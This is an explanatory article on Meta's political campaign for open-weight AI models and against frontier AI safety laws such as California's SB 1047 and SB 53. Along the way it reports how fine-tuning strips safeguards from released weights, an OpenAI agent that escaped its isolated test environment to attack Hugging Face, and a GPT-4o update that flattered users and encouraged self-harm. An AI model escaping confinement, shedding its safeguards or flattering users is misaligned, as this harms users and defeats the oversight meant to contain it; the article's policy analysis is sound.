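# Meta's political advocacy for open models and against AI safety regulation

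## Meta's AI models and the laws at issue

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the few companies that train their own large AI models. Since 2023 it has campaigned for the freedom to publish such models for anyone to download, and against many of the laws that would regulate the most capable ones. Its methods have included letters to legislators, lobbying in Washington and Brussels, allied groups, election spending and direct contact with the US president. Meta says that openness spreads power widely and helps the United States stay ahead of China. Its critics suspect that the campaign mostly serves its business. The dispute centers on developers' loss of control over models once they publish them, and on new laws about what developers owe the public before and after a release.

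### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, places the ways developers release models on a scale of openness. At the closed end, the public cannot use the model at all. At the next level, people can use it through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model on the developer's machines. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model there, which means training it further on their own examples. These models all count as closed because the developer keeps the weights. A model is open-weight if anyone can download the weights. At the open end, the developer also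 publishes the training data and code, and puts no conditions on their use.

Software engineers usually reserve the term "open source" for releases near that far end. Meta uses it for all its open-weight releases, and newspapers often do the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* applies it to any technology whose developers make "key components accessible". Llama, the family of models that Meta released between 2023 and 2025, does not meet the stricter standard, because its licence restricts what users may do and Meta released the code for running the models but not the code for training them. The difference also matters in law. Kitson (2026) explains in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the European Union's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some paperwork, provided that they pose no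 "systemic risk".

### Why a developer cannot take weights back

A closed model runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can screen requests and answers with separate filtering programs, record who made each request, suspend accounts, and quickly replace the model with a corrected version. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy of an open model, because it runs on someone else's machines.

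*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are released. Users can trivially switch off any filters that ship with the weights. Refusals trained into the model are included in the download, but fine-tuning can undo them, and people have already made thousands of text models with the safeguards disabled this way. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, so a developer can at most make removing it laborious.

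They illustrate the recall problem with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b this way, because that is an open-weight model, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but this does not remove copies people have already downloaded. The developer cannot repair those copies remotely and can only publish a better version, which people may not switch to.

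Some defences still work after a model has been downloaded. If a model never saw dangerous material in training, there is less dangerous knowledge for fine-tuning to restore. The International report cites work in which filtering the training data resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of technical knowledge, such as the biology behind weapons. Casper and colleagues are less sure that it works for hacking, where attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge.

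The benefits of open release also come from this loss of control. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Small developers can adapt models they could not afford to train, for example to support a minority language. Outside researchers can examine models in detail. For example, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, let independent safety researchers study a system close to the best of its time. Whether a release is worth its dangers depends on what the model can do. A common measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. Marginal risk is hard to estimate before a release, and a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

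### What the laws ask of developers

A developer of open-weight models has to take most of its precautions before release, while a developer of closed models can keep taking them afterwards.

The laws in question apply to frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time, and they mostly pick these out by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A rule of thumb puts this at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

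6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That amount of training compute is above the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but below the threshold in American state laws. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Meta's revenue was over $160 billion in 2024, so how these state laws apply to it depends on how much compute it uses to train its models.

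The first of these laws was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, report serious safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. In a safety framework, the developer says which dangerous abilities it will look for, what findings would be too dangerous, and what it would do then. Testing a model against such a framework is harder when the weights will be public, because the tests should also cover versions that somebody has fine-tuned to misbehave. Reporting incidents is harder too, because the developer of a closed model can check its own logs, but has to rely on others to learn what a downloaded copy did.

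Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It is the first US law to make large AI developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits examine the company's conduct, they should burden open and closed developers about equally.

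Liability, or legal responsibility for harm, is much harder to apply to open weights. Several parties in turn may have modified the copy that caused the harm, and the International report finds it unclear who should then be accountable. This question was central to the fight over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the legislature passed and Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

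Under pre-release review, a government or an outside body tests a model before the public can use it. None of the three state laws requires this. The European Commission can demand such assessments and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, Kitson reports. Review before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model, so it is more useful for open models than for closed ones. It also takes time, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, as quoted by Axios in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*.

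A company that opposes a state law can try to stop it in the state or ask the federal government for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Lobbying means contacting legislators or officials to influence what they do, and companies that lobby Congress must report their spending every quarter. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

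### From Llama to Muse

Meta released the first of its open-weight Llama models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, with a licence that allowed most commercial use, then Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025.

Llama 4 went badly. Critics alleged that its training data contained the answers to benchmark tests, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta reorganised its AI laboratories, and in June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's cofounder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model on April 8, 2026. Fortune (2026) judged it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals,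 because outsiders could reach it only through Meta's own products or, for a few partners, a private preview of the API. Meta said it hoped to make later versions open.

It began to do so on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported the release together with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg on his views on AI. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and published it under Apache 2.0, a standard and permissive software licence. On the same day, Meta promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks".

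The larger model took a little over nine weeks to arrive. Meanwhile, Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. On October 15, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time. Its name has no version number, and some observers took it for a damaged copy of a newer model. But the software project PyTorch titled its own post *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), and the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, also thinks it is most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta confirms the extra training and says it was added because the weights are open.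 Meta thus kept its August promise, but on tighter terms than Glimmer's. Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence to deploy it. Lambert ranks it as the strongest American open model by some distance, but behind the best Chinese ones.

Meta's best models are closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on October 12, three days before the open release. Meta offered them only through its API and its coding product, Muse Code. According to Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Meta would not say that day whether it would ever open them, although Wang told her, "We're still committed to open source." Later that month, Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reported that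 Wang had said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This is a change from the Llama years, when Meta gave away the best model it offered.

### Who speaks for Meta

Zuckerberg founded the company in 2004 and holds most of the shareholder votes, so his opinions on AI policy are effectively the company's. He has stated them often lately. On July 28, 2026, he argued against a US ban on Chinese models in a Financial Times interview and published a Wall Street Journal article on spreading "superintelligence" widely, as The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals* reports. He published the long essay two weeks later.

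Joel Kaplan has run Meta's dealings with governments as chief global affairs officer since January 2025. He joined the company in 2011, after serving as a deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush. Kaplan announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. His predecessor, former UK deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, joined Meta in 2018 and was president of global affairs from 2022 until Kaplan took over.

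Yann LeCun set up Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013 and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping to develop deep learning. During the debates of 2023 and 2024, he was the best-known scientist to argue publicly that fears of AI catastrophe were overblown. Wang, who heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, now usually explains which models Meta opens and which it keeps closed.

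| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta releases the first Llama model |
| December 2023 | Meta and IBM launch the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | Kaplan succeeds Clegg |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework, which says what dangerous capabilities would stop a release |
| July 2025 | The US Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws; Meta refuses to sign the EU code |
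| August–September 2025 | Meta sets up its first super PACs |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark as a closed model |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, with yearly audits |
| August 10, 2026 | Zuckerberg publishes his essay; Meta releases the open-weight Muse Glimmer |
| October 12, 2026 | Meta releases Muse Wonder as a closed model |
| October 15, 2026 | Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open |

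## Meta's argument for open models and its view of AI risk

### Zuckerberg's four texts, 2024 to 2026

Zuckerberg published his first full case for open models on July 23, 2024, in a letter that accompanied the largest Llama 3.1 model. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones, as the free operating system Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that large companies sold. He argued that open models should have fewer accidents because many outsiders can examine them. On deliberate misuse, he thought a model trained on public information should count as dangerous only if it gave more help than a quick web search. He added that governments and large institutions have more computing power than most attackers, so they could use the same models to defend against them. California's legislature was considering SB 1047 at the time, and Time called the letter "a deft political move",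 since several bills would have limited what companies like Meta could release openly.

Zuckerberg had already set one limit in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop opening its models if a qualitative change in their abilities made doing so irresponsible. He included a similar reservation in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter on Meta's strategy dated July 30, 2025. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, was "now in sight", and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". That was his only mention of open models in the letter.

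*The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on July 28, presented access to superintelligence as the main political question about it. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed* (2026) quotes his complaint that other developers' talk was "so filled with doom". According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wanted broad access to strong models as a protection against hacking, but for biological risks he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment.

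Meta's long August 10 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, expands the article into what Zuckerberg calls a philosophy, with "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He treats nearly all the risks he covers, which are job losses, hacking, biological weapons, government tyranny, rivalry between nations and loss of control over AI, as questions of who holds power over whom. He told Axios that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss.

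Throughout these texts, Zuckerberg holds that AI is more dangerous when a few control it than when many have it. His view of the technology has changed, though. In 2024 he called the worst outcomes "science fiction" scenarios and measured models against a search engine. In 2026 he expected people to use superintelligence within a few years, and he devoted a section to existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ends its control over its future.

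Meta has also changed what it proposes to distribute. In 2024 it was the weights of its best model. In 2026 it is mainly a personal agent, an AI assistant that works for its user around the clock, which Meta would run and offer free or cheaply to billions of people. Meta will also "resume releasing some" open models, but as a lower priority. People who use the agent would depend on Meta to keep providing it, unlike people who have downloaded a model. When Zuckerberg argues for wide access, he often doesn't distinguish between access to an agent and access to model weights.

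### LeCun's argument that the dangers are overstated

LeCun reached similar policy conclusions from a much lower opinion of the technology. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He said a child quickly learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no household robot could do. Speaking for Meta, he took a fairly moderate position. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and said that not every model "can or should be open sourced".

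He was blunter outside the Senate. The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward* reports that he accused the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of using safety as a cover to lobby for rules in their own favor. He thought the real disaster would be a few corporations taking control of AI. In October 2023, according to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that it was "preposterous" to think existing AI could annihilate humanity.

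LeCun also wanted governments to regulate uses of AI and leave research and development alone. On this view, a regulator should examine a medical device that contains a language model, or a website that offers one as a chatbot, but not the model's training. This works well when the user is a hospital or business that a regulator can inspect. It is much less effective against someone who downloads a model to commit a crime, because the authorities can act against that person only after the harm, if at all.

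LeCun announced on November 19, 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year and start a company (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). He wants to build systems that understand the physical world (Channels TV, 2025). His 2026 statements are therefore his own and not Meta's, but he has not softened his view. In a speech at the United Nations that year, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun called the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the 15th century. He argued that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, and invent new things only in coding and mathematics. But finding and exploiting flaws in software is a kind of coding, so by his own account the models are strong at hacking, one of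 the two dangers he plays down.

If LeCun is right, publishing models is fairly safe because the models are limited. Zuckerberg cannot rely on this argument because he believes superintelligence is a few years away. His case for openness has to hold for extremely capable models, and he bases it on the balance of power.

### Wide access as a protection against concentrated power

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument of the 2026 essay runs roughly as follows:

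1. People have conflicting values, so no single superintelligence, and no small group controlling one, could serve everybody.
2. People and institutions with competing interests check one another when none is much stronger than the rest.
3. Giving everyone access to superintelligence keeps any of them from becoming much stronger.
4. Therefore superintelligence should be distributed widely, and governments should distrust measures that restrict it to a few.

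Zuckerberg illustrates this with a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has much better lawyers than the other.

The weak point is the claim that access makes people roughly equal, because running a model takes computing power, which is very unequally distributed. In the common 16-bit format, the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open take up about 1.6 terabytes of memory. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they take up about 400 gigabytes, far more than a household computer can hold, whereas Muse Glimmer, compressed the same way, needs about 15 gigabytes. A company with a large data center can also run many copies of the same model at once, so in the courtroom one side could have a thousand superintelligent lawyers and the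 other side one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 coauthors give the best reply to this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which lists several ways in which published weights spread power even if computing power stays concentrated. Other developers can decide for themselves what the model should and should not do, rather than accept one company's choice. The original developer cannot take the model away from them, and broader access makes the market less concentrated. A small firm can also rent computing power from several competing suppliers, so it is less dependent on any one supplier than a customer of a closed model is. These gains are real, but they come from publishing the weights, so a personal agent that Meta runs on its own machines offers few of them.

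Zuckerberg acknowledges the problem of computing power most clearly when he discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human help. He writes that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of computing. It could then outweigh the rest of the world while using only part of the world's computers. He proposes that the labs build enough capacity to devote "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals and the remainder to self-improvement.

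His own figure suggests that a majority would not be enough. Suppose the self-improving system runs on a share *s* of the world's computing power and gets *k* times as much intelligence from each unit as everybody else does. It outweighs all the others together when

*k* × *s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

With *k* at 100, it needs only about 1% of the world's computing power. If the labs gave 80% to ordinary users and kept 20% for self-improvement, the 20% would outweigh the 80% once it was used just over four times as efficiently. The calculation assumes that the gains stay inside the system that made them. Zuckerberg could answer that they would not, since he thinks AI innovations are "quickly copied and absorbed within months". He could also answer that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time. The danger then depends on how fast the improvement is compared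 with the copying, which nobody knows. Publishing the weights of older models would not settle that question.

Other critics think the argument leaves out the main problem, which is whether people can control these systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, as saying that Meta has chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to pause advanced development and favor AI tools that people can control. If a developer cannot make one powerful agent reliably obey, giving one to everybody balances power among the agents but not necessarily among people.

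Zuckerberg argues that people will not trust an agent with their lives unless it is aligned, meaning that it really pursues their goals. So if billions of people use and scrutinize such agents, he writes in Meta's essay, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This is not convincing, because widespread use shows that people find a product helpful, not that it is safe. For example, users in trials before release liked the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew.

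One can also accept Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power but reject his remedy. The software engineer Jeremy Daly objects that Zuckerberg offers only two options, control by an elite or distribution by Meta. Governments could instead require independent audits, make companies pay for harm their products cause, or regulate the riskiest uses, none of which gives a single institution control of AI.

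### Whether defenders can keep up with attackers

Zuckerberg's second argument is about criminals and terrorists:

1. The model that helps an attacker find a weakness also helps a defender find and repair it.
2. Defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power, and sometimes better models.
3. Therefore, if everyone has strong models, defenders stay ahead and society becomes safer than it would be under restrictions.

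Zuckerberg writes that someone who alone had a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, every system would become more secure. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent that should have been confined to an isolated test environment attacked Hugging Face, as Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* recounts. Zuckerberg says that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch the vulnerabilities. The episode fits his argument well because the attacker was an unreleased model at a closed laboratory, although the repair came after the break-in. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also counts defence as a benefit of open weights, because defenders can run the models on their own machines and depend less on a few suppliers.

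The problem is timing, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, while a defender has to find the weakness, write a fix, test it and persuade everyone to install it. Small hospitals and town governments are slow at this even when the fix is free. Platformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their strongest hacking models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos, to selected defenders first. A developer that publishes weights gives them to attackers and defenders on the same day, but it could give defenders a similar head start by keeping the model closed for a while beforehand. Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for at least nine weeks before it published a version. Zuckerberg accepts some need for a head start, since he wants the government to have early access to new models. He is most confident about the long run, when he expects AI to have made most of the world's code "verifiably secure",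 but Meta is publishing models before that has happened.

Zuckerberg's argument is harder to apply to biology. Engineers can fix a program and distribute the fix worldwide in a day, but a new disease requires a vaccine or drug that people must develop, test, make and distribute. Having the same model as the attacker does not shorten most of those steps, and he does not really claim that it does. He recommends "additional humility" because there are few precedents, and notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done much damage with them. He would control physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speed up the approval of new treatments. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "then we should adjust our strategy".

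Controls on materials are a good idea whatever one thinks of open models. Waiting for harmful cases is a poor plan for published weights, because a developer that then changed its strategy would protect the public only from its next model. Platformer similarly objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that nobody can learn from and then correct, such as an engineered pandemic. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta.) Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is the most useful response, but a developer has to do that before release, and Zuckerberg's essay does not mention it.

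The two arguments are also in tension. Zuckerberg wants a balance of power "that favors individuals" to prevent tyranny, but to stop criminals he wants defenders, mostly governments and large companies, always to have more power and resources than the individuals who might attack. Both conditions could hold if the public as a whole were stronger than the state and the state stronger than any small group. But he does not say how much more computing power the state should have, or what would stop it from using that power against everyone else.

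### Outside scrutiny

Meta's oldest argument comes from ordinary software, and LeCun made it to the Senate before Zuckerberg wrote any of his four texts:

1. A large community of outsiders finds faults that a developer's own staff miss.
2. Outsiders can look for faults more thoroughly when they have the model itself.
3. The developer and the community can then repair the faults, and users can install the repaired version.
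4. Therefore open models become safer than closed ones.

The claims about finding faults have good support. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, and Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack an open model with the tools real attackers would use. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire old models, so other scientists can no longer repeat experiments done on them, as they could with an open model.

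A fault found in a model is harder to repair than one found in ordinary software. A programmer can read a program, find the line that causes the fault and change it, but nobody can do this with hundreds of billions of weights. The usual remedy is more training, which may only partly work. Outsiders also have less to examine than with real open-source software, because Meta has generally kept the training data private. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need the data to trace where a model's biases come from, or to check whether the answers to a benchmark were in the training text.

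An attacker also has no reason to install a repaired version, and honest users can undo a repair by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

Researchers disagree about how open release affects the risk from undiscovered flaws. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to reduce the danger that one flaw affects many products at once, because developers customize them in different ways. Tse and colleagues worry that if a few open models underlie a large share of the world's applications, a flaw in one will spread to every model derived from it, and no central host will be able to correct it for everybody. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much developers change the models they build on.

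Outside scrutiny is therefore a strong reason to give researchers access to model weights, and their findings can make later models safer, including closed ones. Scrutiny offers much less reassurance about a model whose weights are already public.

### The marginal-risk test and the evidence

All three objections assume that an open model gives attackers something they did not already have. Kapoor and colleagues designed a test of this marginal risk, with closed models and older technology such as web search as the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, lists its six steps. They are easier to follow with an example, here a criminal group that might use a new open model to break into hospitals:

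1. Specify the threat. Who are the attackers, what skills do they have, and what would they use the model for?
2. Analyze the existing risk without open models. How often do such groups already break into hospitals with the tools they have?
3. Analyze the existing defences. How many of these attacks do hospitals stop?
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. How much more do the attackers achieve with the open model?
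5. Analyze how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Could hospitals use the same model to repair their systems in time?
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answers.

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied this to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including hacking, biological weapons, disinformation and scams. They found that most of the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk, and that researchers had reached different conclusions partly because they had carried out different steps. They thought the marginal risk was low where there was experience with earlier technology, as with automated searches for software flaws.

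This was mainly a finding that the evidence was insufficient, though defenders of open models have often treated it as a finding that the models are safe. One of the paper's 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta. Another, Dawn Song, has since become Meta's vice president of AI research. Platformer reported that in July 2026 Song joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in calling on the US government for a framework to slow the pace of development. So even Meta's senior researchers do not all share Zuckerberg's opinion of the risks.

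The models of early 2024 were also much weaker. The reassuring judgment on hacking is now the most outdated, because closed developers are holding back models over their hacking abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would do so, but they affect the comparison between open and closed release. If a company relies on safeguards to make a model acceptable, and users can remove those safeguards from a published copy, publishing the weights adds more risk than offering the same model as a service.

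OpenAI made the most direct attempt to measure the added risk in August 2025. Before publishing gpt-oss, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" danger level. Compared with the open-weight models already available, it was perhaps slightly better at biology and did not substantially advance what was possible. The results warrant some caution because OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it. Still, this is the right kind of experiment because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into, rather than how the model behaves when released.

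Tse and colleagues wrote a November 2026 assessment jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger of open release. They conclude that open release amplifies misuse because developers cannot see what people do with the model or enforce labels on the text and images it produces. For a given dangerous ability, they want the warning level set lower for an open model than for a closed one. But they also say that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and alter that, for now, the added danger comes mostly from well-resourced attackers. They found no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk of people losing control of AI, and they cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of releasing weights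 may outweigh the additional risk.

The evidence so far does not show that existing open models have caused a catastrophe or made one likely. It also does not show that publishing weights is safe in general, because the risk depends on what each model can do.

The added risk of an open release also depends on what the model is compared with. Zuckerberg compared Llama with a search engine in 2024, but in many fields a strong model in 2026 would help an attacker more than a search engine does. Comparison with other open models is more favorable to Meta. Muse Spark Open is behind the best Chinese ones, so an attacker who could not get it would probably lose little. But Zuckerberg writes in his essay that he wants American open models to be "the best globally", partly to compete with China. If Meta achieved that, its next release would give attackers something they could not download anywhere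 else, and Meta could no longer defend the release by pointing to what was already available.

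## The campaign against California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Meta wrote to Wiener in June to object. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described this as the first time the company had publicly attacked state regulation of AI. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

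### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

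Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties. Otherwise, the original developer stayed responsible. Developers also had to consider the risks from copies of a model, altered or not, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". The definition of that term appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove safeguards. Other clauses, however, required developers to test for that kind of change.

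Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", how it would test the model, how the tests accounted for later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request. It also had to protect the model against theft and be able to promptly stop training and shut down every copy under its control.

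Critical harm meant one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human supervision, in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them
- other harms of comparable severity

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" such a harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer made this judgment itself and needed no licence or other government approval.

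The bill required an independent auditor to check the developer's compliance every year from 2026. The developer also had to report safety incidents, such as theft of the weights or a model acting on its own initiative, to the attorney general within 72 hours. This duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it seems to have excluded most incidents with downloaded copies. The bill also protected whistleblowers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about these protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

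The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Civil penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the market price of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, which is very little for Meta. The serious financial risk was a lawsuit after a catastrophe, because a court could also award damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap.

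### Whether the bill would have covered Llama

Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. Training it took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the bill's compute threshold. A model had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered, so the bill would not have applied to Llama 3.1 regardless of how much Meta had spent on it.

A successor could easily have passed the first threshold. It would have needed about 2.6 times as much training compute. If Meta had increased the weights and the training text by the same factor, each would have had to grow by the square root of 2.6, or about 1.6. At six operations per weight and token, that gives:

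6 × (6.58 × 10^11) × (2.53 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations

That is a model with about 658 billion weights, trained on about 25 trillion tokens. It would probably have passed the cost threshold as well. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic figure for the Nvidia H100 chips Meta was using, the training run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.44 per chip-hour. Cloud companies generally charged more than that in 2024.

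The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 18 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. Five weeks later, Meta released a model that used more than a third. Wiener could truthfully say that the bill covered no existing public model, but Meta had good reason to consider whether its next model would be covered.

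### Meta's letter and the changing text

Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, signed the five-page letter. He wrote that Meta shared Wiener's aim of safe and responsible development, but he objected that the bill required compliance with standards that did not exist, placed unrealistic duties on providers of open models, and would deter companies from releasing them.

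The bill changed a good deal that summer. Press reports date the letter only to a Tuesday in June, so Sherman may have been answering either the text of June 5 or the version that the Assembly committee proposed on June 18. Wiener then made further amendments in August. The wording changed on most of the points that mattered to Meta:

| Subject | Text of June 5 | Committee version, June 18 | Final text, August |
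|---|---|---|---|
| Outside guidance on safety | Implement all of it | Consider it | Consider it |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Copies that other people alter | Reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from making a copy that causes critical harm | Reasonable safeguards to prevent copies from causing critical harm | Reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards |
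| Harm possible without the model | Excluded unless the model made it significantly easier | Excluded only if it came from publicly accessible information | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information, or if the model did not materially enable the harm |
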